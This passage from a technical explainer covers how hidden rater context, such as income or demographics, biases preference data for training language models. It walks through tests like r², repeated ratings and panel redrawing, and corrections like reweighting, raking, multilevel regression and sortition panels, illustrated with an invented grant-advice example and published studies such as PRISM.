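The same calculation works for the scores in the grant example. Under the rating mix, the two answers have means of 4.8 and 5, so the variance of the means is 0.01. The variance within each answer is 2.56 for the one with the grant information, as computed earlier, and 0 for the other, which gives an average of 1.28. So r² = 0.01/(0.01 + 1.28), or about 0.008, and more than 99% of the variation comes from income.

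Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where they knew the hidden context to be the labelling criterion.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was clearly lower for the combined data, so the method detected the mixture without access to the criterion. But r² values are not comparable between versions. The categorical version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values, gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, the same as the normal version gave for the mixture. No general cutoff therefore separates alarming r² values from acceptable ones, and a developer should compare data sets, or parts of one data set, using the same version.

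The fitted spreads can also show which alternatives hidden context affects. In a simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1, a hidden variable affected only those from 0.8 upwards, and the method gave wide distributions only to those. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest spreads and work out what people might be disagreeing about.

A high r² is only weakly reassuring, because it depends on the rating mix. If no low-income students had rated the answers, every rater would have scored them 4 and 5, and r² would be exactly 1. The test can't detect a context absent from the data, and it will understate the effect of a rare one.

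A low r² can also be a false alarm. The definition of hidden context includes raters' random errors, which lower r² but would affect any panel in the same way. The method also treats an answer's distribution of utilities as independent of every other answer's. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises it for this, because an annotator's context persists from one judgment to the next. Suppose half of the raters value answer A at 8 and half at 4, and the same is true of answer B. These distributions are consistent with two different cases. If the same raters value both answers at 8, everyone is indifferent between A and B and the mix is irrelevant. If the raters who value A at 8 are the ones who value B at 4, the choice depends entirely on the mix.

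### Asking the same person twice

Asking raters the same question twice can separate lasting disagreement from random error. In the grant example, suppose that raters compare the two answers instead of scoring them, and that 20% of the comparisons favour the answer with the information. The mix of raters matters if 20% of them always prefer that answer, but not if every rater is unsure and picks it one time in five. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% in both. But when one rater answers the same question twice, the two answers never differ in the first case and differ 32% of the time in the second.

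Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general result. Code each choice as +1 or −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in their average choice. Then

(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement within raters) = τ/2.

In the grant example, τ is 0.64 if 20% of raters always prefer the information and zero if everyone is unsure. The paper also proves that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can recover τ, except when the raters are unanimous. The same data could also come from raters who have no preference and pick at random when they have to choose. Offering a "no preference" option shows how common this is.

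The developer needs repeats for only a subset of the questions. The estimate of τ comes from the average product of each rater's two choices, and if 400 raters answer the same question twice, the standard error of that average is at most 0.05. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data, and real raters may remember their first answer. If raters repeat a question ten minutes later, they are in much the same state, so the effect of that state looks like a lasting difference between people, whereas if they repeated it on another day, the effect would look like inconsistency within one person.

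In 44 cases in PRISM, one participant rated two or more identical responses to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 5.8 points out of 100 on average. When different participants rated the same response to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. This comparison exaggerates the lasting differences between participants, because the identical responses usually appeared side by side and the gap between highest and lowest grows with the number of raters. People also use scales differently. Three participants gave scores of 1, 24 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello", which can hardly reflect deep differences in values. Rescaling each participant's scores to remove such habits left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, as one would expect if much of the difference was in how harshly participants scored.

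### Redrawing the panel

Even lasting disagreement is harmless if it never changes which alternative is chosen. A developer can test this by drawing many new panels from the existing raters, having each panel choose an alternative, and measuring how often the choice changes and how much utility the target population loses.

The result depends on the mix of the new panels. If the developer in the grant example draws panels of 100 raters at random from the original data, a panel will contain 20 low-income students on average. It will choose the answer with the information only if it contains 26 or more, which occurs about 9% of the time. With panels of 1,000, this almost never happens. The choice looks stable, especially with larger panels, because these draws test only for chance variation in recruiting from the old mix. If each panel instead contains 50 low-income and 50 high-income students,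 every panel chooses the answer with the information.

A developer can resample the ratings to match a target mix only if the dataset records each rating's context. If it doesn't, the developer could recruit a small new panel in the target proportions and have it rate only the leading alternatives.

Each draw should take all of one rater's ratings. Drawing individual ratings treats 50 scores from one harsh rater as if they came from 50 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares the two approaches in tests of whether one model outperforms another. Keeping track of each rater's behaviour across items gave higher p-values, meaning weaker evidence of a difference. In a chatbot safety data set, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure of error. If separate teams rated separate batches, differences between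 teams add more variance, so the developer should redraw teams as well.

### What different panels chose in PRISM

The PRISM study contains the fullest public example of such a test. Its ratings date from late 2023 and cover 21 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The rankings are now only of historical interest, but the effects of sampling would arise with any set of models. Each participant started several conversations with their own prompts, and up to four models answered. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

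Kirk and colleagues first ranked the models by how often they won head-to-head comparisons, using the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. The ranking depended on the topic. Zephyr-7b did well when participants raised something controversial and poorly when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. The ranking also depended on where participants were from. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa.

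Some of this movement is probably noise, since the regional groups were much smaller than the whole sample. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the draws barely separated the top ten models. Each draw produced about 2,800 comparisons, or only about 14 per pair of models. With very small panels, almost any model could rank highly.

To measure the consequences, they let panels choose a model and then calculated how well it suited other people. They used seven ways of drawing a panel:

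- 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the census
- 100 men
- 100 white people
- 100 people aged 45 or over

Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average. Kirk and colleagues then computed the welfare this choice would bring the whole population and three groups that the restricted panels left out: people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. They measured welfare both as the chosen model's average rating and as the probability that a person would rate it highest among the models they saw. They repeated the draws many times, separately for the American and British samples.

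Small panels were more likely to choose a worse model. In the American data, a representative panel of 100 was at least as likely as an all-male panel of the same size to choose a model that reached any given level of average welfare for the population. Panels from a single group also tended to choose models that served people outside that group less well.

All-white panels appeared to produce higher average welfare across the whole American population than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off. A likely explanation for the higher average is that white people were the majority, so a panel of 100 white people estimated the majority's favourite more precisely than a mixed panel could. A developer who checked only the population average would have preferred the all-white panel, so the test needs to report welfare for each group as well as for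 the whole target population.

No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among four. The study dealt only with choosing between finished models. Training on a different mix, as other researchers have since done by reweighting the PRISM ratings, might have larger or smaller effects.

A redrawn panel can choose only among the answers it is shown, so the test may find no disagreement because those answers are too similar. If every candidate answer omitted the grant, all students would give every answer a 5 and changing the panel would make no difference. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in practice. When they offered people answers that expressed contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones, preferences varied widely within each of the five countries. But 21 language models,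 answering the same prompts in English, almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model generated four answers independently, the set contained one with a traditional leaning only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. The answers in PRISM also came from 21 models, but they were too similar for standard training methods to learn preferences along these dimensions. Before trusting a finding of no disagreement, a developer should check that the candidate answers differ in ways that people might care about.

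### Training on one group's feedback

The mix of raters could matter less when training a model than when choosing between finished ones, because training combines the feedback with everything the model learned before. Ali and colleagues tested this in experiments published in November 2025. They drew on their survey of American and German raters, which had produced 27,375 ratings of answers to prompts about gender. They fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on feedback from one group at a time, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black raters. Both groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

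| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.010). In each case, feedback from the group that had judged the original answers more severely produced the model that scored better. The effects were also confined to the quality being rated. For example, women's feedback on toxicity did not significantly change the model's emotional awareness.

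These effects are modest, equivalent to about 3 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's feedback. Replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote reduced that benefit to 0.158, so how the ratings were combined mattered more than the raters' gender. One reason may be that people within each group disagreed substantially, which limits how much demographics can explain.

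The experiments also replaced one group entirely with another, whereas most real mismatches are smaller. If the effect were proportional to the change in the mix, a shift of 30 percentage points, as in the grant example, would change even the largest of the three differences by only about 0.015.

Even when the average change is small, some users may be affected a lot, and this cannot be detected from the scores of a single automated judge. Estimating the regret would require members of both groups to rate both models' answers, as PRISM participants rated models chosen by other people's panels.

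## Reweighting when the context of each rating was recorded

A developer who recorded the hidden context of each rating can often correct the average without collecting new ratings. The developer gives more weight to ratings from groups that are underrepresented in the data and less to those from overrepresented groups. Survey researchers have long corrected unbalanced samples this way.

### How the weights correct the average

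The importance weights w(z) = Q(z)/P(z) turn the average difference between two answers in the data into the average in deployment, as shown earlier. The same cancellation works for the utility of a single answer:

E_P[w·u] = Σ_z P(z) · (Q(z)/P(z)) · u(a,z) = Σ_z Q(z) · u(a,z) = E_Q[u].

Suppose that 1,000 students rated both answers in the invented grant example.

| | Low-income students | High-income students | Total |
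|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each answer | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each rating | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | |
| Weighted number of ratings | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted points with the grant information | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Weighted points without it | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives means of 6 and 5, the same as for the students served.

A learning algorithm minimises a loss instead of calculating means directly, but the same weights work there. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weighting each squared error by the ratio of the two distributions turns the average error in the training data into the average error in the target population. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) restates the result. In the notation used here,

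E_Q[(c − u)²] = E_P[w · (c − u)²].

The right-hand side is smallest at c = E_P[w·u]/E_P[w], which equals E_Q[u] because the average weight is 1. Shimodaira's weights depend on the observed input and correct for covariate shift, whereas the weights here depend on the hidden context, which the developer uses during training but doesn't give to the model.

One weight per group is enough if each group's requests, and the answers it rates, have the same distribution in the data as in deployment. In an earlier variation of the example, low-income students gave 40% of the ratings on requests about fees. The weights raise their share to (0.4 × 2.5)/(0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0.625), or 73%. This share is correct if low-income users ask about fees as often as low-income raters did.

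Uneven assignment of raters breaks this condition. In the earlier example, harsh raters gave 80% of the better answer's ratings and 20% of the worse answer's, so the developer has to calculate separate weights for each answer. Suppose that half of the users are harsh. For the better answer, harsh ratings get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and lenient ratings get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For the worse answer, these weights are swapped. The weighted averages are then 6 for the better answer and 5 for the worse, which restores the better answer's true one-point lead.

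### Stable utilities, overlap and correct shares

The derivation assumes that u(a,z) is the same for raters and users. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, call this assumption invariance and point out that it rules out any unmeasured factor that affects responses beyond the recorded characteristics. It could easily fail in the grant example, because low-income students who volunteer to rate college advice may be unusually interested in grants. If they score the information 8 but low-income users would score it 5.5, the weighted mean is still 6, while the true mean is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.75. Weighting the ratings would then change the choice from the right one to the wrong one.

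Weighting also needs overlap, because no weight can make up for a group that gave no ratings. A developer can merge a missing group with a similar one, but this assumes that the two groups have the same utilities.

Finally, the target shares have to be roughly right. If the developer in the grant example assumes a low-income share of 50% and the true share is 40%, the estimated difference between the answers is 1.0 instead of 0.6, but the same answer is still better. That would change only if the true share were below the 25% threshold.

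### Choosing the groups

The first step is to choose the characteristics that define the groups, which can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tested both choices on three 2016 surveys, each with over 10,000 people who had volunteered for online panels. It compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, on subjects such as voting, technology and household finances.

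Before weighting, the estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, education, ethnicity and region reduced the average error only to 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to about 6 at best. The choice among seven statistical methods made much less difference. The most common method left the same average error with 8,000 respondents as with 2,000.

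Weighting even made the estimates of people's finances worse. The respondents were poorer than the general population but better educated. Correcting for education gave more influence to people with less schooling, who tended to be poorer still. A developer who recorded parents' education but not income could make the same mistake. If the raters included too few low-income students but too many whose parents had no degree, weighting by education would further reduce the share of low-income students.

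These results fit the covariance formula, in which weights matter only if they correlate with the outcome. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends starting with social science research on which characteristics influence both who becomes an annotator and how they label. The developer then has to collect those characteristics from the raters and find reliable population figures for them.

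### Post-stratification and raking

If the developer knows the target share of every group, they can then use *post-stratification*, which adjusts the group shares in a sample to known population shares. *Inference from Non-Random Samples Using Bayesian Machine Learning* (2021) weights each person in group j by N_j/n_j, the group's size in the population divided by its size in the sample. Eckman and colleagues instead divide the group's share of the population by its share of the sample. The two versions differ only by a constant factor, which cancels when the developer divides by the total weight.

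But seven characteristics with four categories each produce 4⁷ = 16,384 groups, and official statistics seldom give the size of each one. The developer may know only the *margins*, the separate totals for each characteristic. *Raking* can then find suitable weights by adjusting them to match one characteristic's totals at a time, repeating until all the totals match.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 student raters are from rural areas, and that 40% of the students served are rural. The developer knows this 40% share and the 50% low-income share, but not how many students are both rural and low-income.

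| | Raters | After matching income | After matching region | Final weighted number | Final weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, rural | 50 | 125 | 229 | 222 | 4.44 |
| Low-income, urban | 150 | 375 | 288 | 278 | 1.85 |
| High-income, rural | 150 | 94 | 171 | 178 | 1.19 |
| High-income, urban | 650 | 406 | 312 | 322 | 0.50 |

The developer first multiplies the low-income groups by 2.5 and the high-income groups by 0.625. The weighted total for rural students is then 219 but should be 400, so the developer multiplies both rural groups by 400/219 and both urban groups by 600/781. This raises the low-income total to 517, so the developer corrects income again. After a few more rounds, the income and rural/urban totals both match their targets.

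Pew Research Center and many other pollsters use raking as their standard method, largely because it needs only the margins. Many sets of weights could match the same margins, and raking selects the least uneven set by a chosen measure. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) proves that raking's repeated adjustments solve this optimisation problem.

Raking adjusts only the totals for each characteristic and keeps the association between them that existed among the raters, so it can't establish how many students are both rural and low-income. In the example it gives 222 per 1,000, but the true number could be 300 with the same totals. This error doesn't affect the weighted average if income and region each add a separate amount to the difference between the answers. But the average can be wrong if the grant matters especially to students who are both rural and low-income.

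According to *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019), raking on many characteristics can also produce highly variable weights and unstable estimates. One compromise, from *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021), is to match the separate margins exactly and their combinations only approximately.

### Raters who gave different numbers of ratings

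Some people rate far more answers than others. To give every rater in a group the same influence, the developer divides the weight of each rating by N_i, the number of ratings that rater i gave.

The group weights then have to be based on the number of raters, not ratings. Suppose that 100 low-income students gave two ratings each and 100 high-income students gave eight each. Low-income students gave 20% of the ratings but are 50% of the raters. Dividing the weight of each rating by two for low-income students and by eight for high-income students gives each group a total weight of 100, which already matches the target. If the developer also applied the weights of 2.5 and 0.625, the totals would be 250 and 62.5. Low-income students would have 80% of the influence, and the mean with the grant information would be 7.2 instead of 6.

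Equal influence is appropriate when the target weights people equally. If the target weights requests equally, each group's total weight should match its share of requests. Dividing by N_i within a group still keeps one prolific rater from dominating it.

### Fitting and checking the weighted model

The last step is to train the model on the weighted loss. For numerical scores, the developer minimises

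Σ_i (w_i/N_i) · Σ_j (f(x_j,a_j) − r_j)²,

where w_i is the group weight of rater i, the second sum runs over that rater's ratings r_j, and f is the utility function. (The same weights work on losses for pairwise comparisons, but they then estimate a different average.)

The developer must weight the test data too. For the answer with the information, the prediction is 4.8 from the unweighted grant ratings and 6 from the weighted ones.

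| Prediction | Mean squared error, old mix | Mean squared error, deployment mix |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2.56 | 5.44 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Ordinary held-out ratings have the old mix of contexts, so they make the corrected model look worse. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between models, and a weighted form of cross-validation that solves it.

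*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found a milder form of this in health survey data. Models trained with and without survey weights performed about equally in an unweighted evaluation, and weighted training showed an advantage only when the evaluation was also weighted. For teams that can make only one change, the paper recommends weighting the evaluation first. This is sensible for utility models too, since the weighted evaluation shows whether retraining is worthwhile.

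### Predicting by group, then averaging

A developer can fit a model that predicts each group's ratings and then average the predictions using the target shares, instead of weighting the ratings before fitting. In the grant example, the model predicts 8 and 4 for the two groups, and the average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. This equals the weighted mean, as it always does when the prediction for each group is that group's mean rating.

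The two methods differ when some groups are small. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MrP) lets such groups borrow information from the rest of the data. In a simple version, the estimate for a group with n raters is

(n · group mean + k · prediction from the other groups)/(n + k),

where k is large if raters vary a lot within groups and groups differ little from one another. Suppose five raters are both rural and low-income, their mean score is 10, the other groups suggest 8, and k is 5. The estimate is then 9. Weighting would take the 10 at face value and multiply it by the group's full target share. With 500 raters the estimate would be 9.98, so borrowing hardly affects large groups.

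Giordano and colleagues compared MrP with raking on a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, using US census data as the target. In the raw data, 46% had kept their surnames. MrP reduced the estimate to 29% and raking to 26%. The standard errors work out to about 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points, and the raking estimate depended on some weights above 30. Both methods adjusted for education and decade of marriage separately. Raking also happened to balance the combinations of the two, whereas MrP left them clearly unbalanced. The true rate is unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate was closer.

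MrP also works for ratings of AI systems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the study that found large differences in rankings by age, recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 demographic groups. Counting the groups equally would have given small minorities far too much influence. The study therefore estimated an overall skill for each of 28 language models, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and averaged the adjustments using census shares as weights. Because the adjustments are added together, the researchers needed only the margins, but the statistical model, like raking, cannot represent a preference found only among, say, older Hispanic Democrats.

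*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicts the ratings of individuals rather than groups. Its data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of these averages.

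| Model | Average error for one annotator (scale 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.90 |
| Group characteristics only | 0.81 |
| Individual annotator and groups | 0.61 |

The single prediction for everyone was also less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). With individual predictions, the errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62. For the average rating of ten annotators, the jury model had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

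A developer can change a jury's make-up without retraining, and so can quickly try several target mixes. The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. In the grant example, a jury of 12 with three low-income students would be evenly balanced, and a fourth would tip it towards including the information. When 16 online moderators chose their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as a jury matching the data set would have, and 14% of the classifications changed. But the 14% comes from a comparison with a standard classifier, not with a jury in the original proportions, so the prediction method may account for part of the change.

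The gain from individual predictions suggests that much of the disagreement is within demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence by training language models to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, in five tasks that included judging offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. For annotators who also appeared in the training data, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and knowing which annotator gave the rating improved them much more. For new annotators, demographic information made almost no difference. The small improvement from demographics came mostly from annotators with unusual combinations of characteristics, which in effect identified them.

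Weighting by demographics can also fail to help, because reweighting groups that give the same ratings doesn't change the average. But group averages can differ even when group membership predicts individual ratings poorly. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by 0.4 points on average and that scores within each have a standard deviation of 2. Knowing the group then explains only about 1% of the variance, but moving 30 percentage points of weight from one group to the other would still change the average by 0.12, enough to reverse a close choice.

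Predicting by group is better than weighting when some groups have few ratings, when the target mix will change often, or when the developer wants to see how each group fares. Weighting is simpler and safer when every group has plenty of ratings, because it doesn't depend on a model of how groups differ. It also fits easily into existing training code.

### Giving the model the context

If the system will know each user's context, the developer can train a model of u(x,a,z) and supply z with each request. In the grant example, this achieves the average of 6.5 mentioned earlier, while weighting can achieve at most 6 because it still chooses one answer for everyone. The target mix also stops mattering if the model has learned each group's utilities well.

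*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) tested existing models on pairs of contexts that reverse which of two answers is better. The models made some use of the context but sometimes did not fully account for it. Fine-tuning a reward model on such data greatly improved its predictions for specific contexts. The paper also proves that the total error is at most the error in identifying the context plus the error in judging answers within it.

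The first of these errors can cancel the benefit. Suppose that the assistant has to guess each student's income, guesses correctly with probability p in both groups and always acts on its guess. The average score is

0.5 × (8p + 5(1 − p)) + 0.5 × (5p + 4(1 − p)) = 4.5 + 2p.

This exceeds 6 only if p is above 75%. With less accurate guesses, showing everyone the grant information is better.

Supplying the context is therefore the best option when users state it themselves or the system already has it for a good reason. It is unsuitable when everyone must receive the same answer or when asking for the context would be intrusive. It also isn't always right to give users the answers that similar people prefer. For example, a developer may want to rely on rested raters' judgments even for tired users, and can do so by giving those judgments more weight.

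### A test with simulated annotators

Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) is a simple form of weighting that copies ratings from underrepresented groups. Eckman and colleagues tested it in a simulation, where they could know the correct answer. For each of 3,000 tweets, they used 12 real annotations to calculate how often people found it offensive. They then invented two types of annotator, each making up half of the population. Type A was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same amount.

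A representative data set had six annotations of each type per tweet. An unbalanced one kept all six from type A but only three from type B. The post-stratification weights were 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR used one copy of each type A annotation and two of each type B annotation. In the grant example, multiplying 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so each low-income rating would appear four times. Weights that don't scale to small whole numbers need rounding, so the match is only approximate.

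Eckman and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on each data set and compared its predicted probabilities with the true share of people who found each tweet offensive. The model trained on the unbalanced data became less accurate as the difference between the two types' ratings grew. This is expected, because having two type A annotations for each type B annotation lowers the average by a third of each type's offset, or up to 10 points. The model trained on the PAIR data stayed about as accurate as the one trained on representative data.

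The F1 score, a common measure of yes-or-no classification, barely differed between the models. It depends only on whether each prediction falls above or below a cutoff, and few predictions changed sides from one model to another. The mix of annotators was therefore unimportant for a filter that makes yes-or-no decisions at that cutoff, but a developer who looked only at F1 would miss its effect on a system that uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which tweets a moderator should see first.

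The results for hate speech were unclear. Annotators applied this label to only 16.7% of the examples, and the unbalanced data often produced better probabilities than the representative data. The design may be partly responsible, because type A's probability of using the label could not fall below zero, so the two types' offsets no longer cancelled for many tweets. On tweets that divided the original annotators almost evenly, the offsets still cancelled, and PAIR appeared to help with hate speech too.

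The simulation is a favourable test, because the two recorded types fully explained the systematic differences between annotators. Groups recorded in real data rarely explain so much. Copying annotations also adds no new opinions, so counting three type B annotators as six doubles the weight of any peculiarities those three have.

### Weighting everyone or training on a panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested reweighting on real preferences, the PRISM ratings of chatbot answers. Their method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which often choose members by *sortition*, a lottery subject to demographic quotas. They set quotas for seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, to match US adults. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

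Many panels satisfy the quotas, so the researchers used an algorithm to set the probability of drawing each one. It maximizes the smallest selection probability of any rater, then the second smallest, and so on. Rater i's resulting selection probability, π_i, tends to be higher if they come from a group that PRISM underrepresents.

They then used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. One version learned from a single panel drawn by the lottery. Another learned from all the raters, with each person's comparisons weighted by π_i/N_i. In expectation, these two methods have the same objective. If L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, the panel's objective is the sum of L_i over its members, divided by 145. Rater i is a member with probability π_i, so averaging over all possible panels gives

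(1/145) · Σ_i π_i · L_i,

which is exactly the weighted objective.

The researchers evaluated the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Share of other models' answers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.5% |
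| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 53.0% |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 50.1% |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 48.2% |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 37.2% |

The weighted model beat the unweighted model in 52.0% of direct comparisons, and the panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8%. This gap needs explaining if the weighted and panel methods have the same expected objective.

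One possible reason is luck in the choice of panel. The objectives are equal only on average over many panels, and Sana and colleagues trained on one. Its 145 members may have happened to prefer answers that suited the 75 principles. The confidence interval for the panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, covers variation in the judge's rankings but not in the choice of panel. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with two smaller versions of Llama, but a panel with such preferences could produce that order at every model size.

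The panel model also saw each comparison many more times. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full data but about 20 through the panel's, so Llama may simply have learned more from repeated training on a small data set. The researchers partly tested this explanation by training the panel model for only 2,200 updates, after which its parameters had changed about as much as those of the models trained on all the data. It still ranked first, by a slightly smaller margin, but it had seen each comparison about 12 times. Both models trained on small data sets beat the two trained on the full set, which could reflect repetition as well as representative raters.

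The way the researchers applied the weights may have reduced their effect. They trained the model on small batches of about 32 comparisons and divided each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights. This keeps the updates at a steady size, but it also gives a batch of mostly low-weight raters as much influence as a batch of high-weight ones. In a batch of one, the weight would cancel completely. With 32 comparisons the distortion is smaller, but it can still be noticeable if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

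Even the small advantage of the weighted model is hard to attribute to demographics. The unweighted model did not divide by N_i either, so people who supplied more comparisons had more influence on it. A third version that divided by N_i but ignored demographics would have separated the two effects.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members in the United States and 27 in the United Kingdom. The method therefore assumes that a British rater has the same preferences as an American of the same age, education, religion and so on. PRISM's results make this doubtful, since the models' rankings differed by region. PRISM's US sample should have represented Americans better, yet the panel model beat the model trained on that sample 57.6% of the time. This weakens the view that the panel model won because the panel represented the US public.

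No member of that public rated the answers. GPT-5.2's rankings were largely consistent with one another, but that doesn't show that Americans would agree with them. The judge also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. This preference is too weak to explain the panel's success, but a difference in length could account for part of the weighted model's two-point advantage.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of training data affected the model's behaviour, but weak evidence for discarding nine-tenths of the ratings to use only a panel's. A more decisive test would be to train models on several panels from the lottery and on several random groups of 145 raters chosen without quotas, with the same number of passes through each set of ratings. A representative sample of Americans could then rate the models' answers.

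## When weights are unreliable or change little

Weighting works well in the invented grant example because low-income students gave 200 of the 1,000 ratings and the two income groups want different things. If only a few low-income students had given ratings, the weighted average would depend heavily on those few. If the groups had similar preferences, weighting would hardly change the average. In a large neural network, even good weights can lose their effect during training.

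### Contexts with no ratings

If no low-income student had rated the answers, the weight for that group would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. This is a failure of overlap, which no choice of weights can repair. Let d_L be the number of points by which low-income students prefer the answer with the grant information. The mean preference among the students served is then

0.5 × d_L + 0.5 × (−1),

which is positive if d_L is above 1 and negative if it is below. High-income students' ratings contain no information about d_L.

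Software can hide the problem. A program that calculates weights only for the groups in the data would give every high-income rating the same weight and return −1.0 as the "corrected" mean.

Overlap also has to hold for each answer and each type of request. Low-income students may have rated hundreds of answers but none that mentioned the grant. Raking can hide such gaps because it can match the totals for income and for region even if no rater is both rural and low-income. The developer then has to assume that the missing group resembles another one, calculate bounds on how much its ratings could change the result, or recruit some of its members.

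### Effective sample size

When a group gave a few ratings, its weight exists but may be very large. The *effective sample size* measures the cost in precision. It is the number of equally weighted ratings that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones, and the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for it is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

To see why, suppose the ratings are independent, each with variance σ². The weighted mean then has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary mean of n_eff ratings has variance σ²/n_eff, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

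The table applies it to 1,000 ratings when the target share of low-income students is 50%.

| | Low-income students gave 20% | Low-income students gave 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income ratings | 200 | 20 |
| Weight of each | 2.5 | 25 |
| Weight of each high-income rating | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Σw | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Σw² | 1,562.5 | 12,755 |
| Effective sample size | 640 | 78 |

So far, everyone in an income group has given the same scores. Suppose instead that students' preferences for the grant information vary around the group means of +3 and −1 with a standard deviation of 3. The weighted mean still has an expected value of 1.0, but its standard error is 3/√640 = 0.12 if low-income students gave 20% of the ratings and 3/√78 = 0.34 if they gave 2%.

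The formula assumes that the ratings are independent. If two students gave all 20 low-income ratings, the estimate would be far less precise than one from 78 independent ratings, so a developer should count raters as well as ratings. A high effective sample size also doesn't prove overlap between the rating data and deployment. With no low-income raters, every weight would be equal and the formula would give 1,000, the full number of ratings.

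### Clipping and flattening

A developer can limit large weights in two common ways. *Clipping* sets a maximum and reduces any larger weight to it. *Flattening* raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 makes all weights equal and λ = 1 leaves them unchanged. Both methods reduce the variance of the weighted average but bias it by leaving part of the mismatch uncorrected.

In the original example, square-root weights (λ = 0.5) are √2.5 = 1.58 for low-income students and √0.625 = 0.79 for high-income students. The weighted numbers of ratings are 316 and 632, so the low-income share rises from one fifth to one third, compared with one half under full weights. The effective sample size is 900, up from 640 with full weights. The mean preference falls from +1.0 with full weights to +0.33, but including the information is still better.

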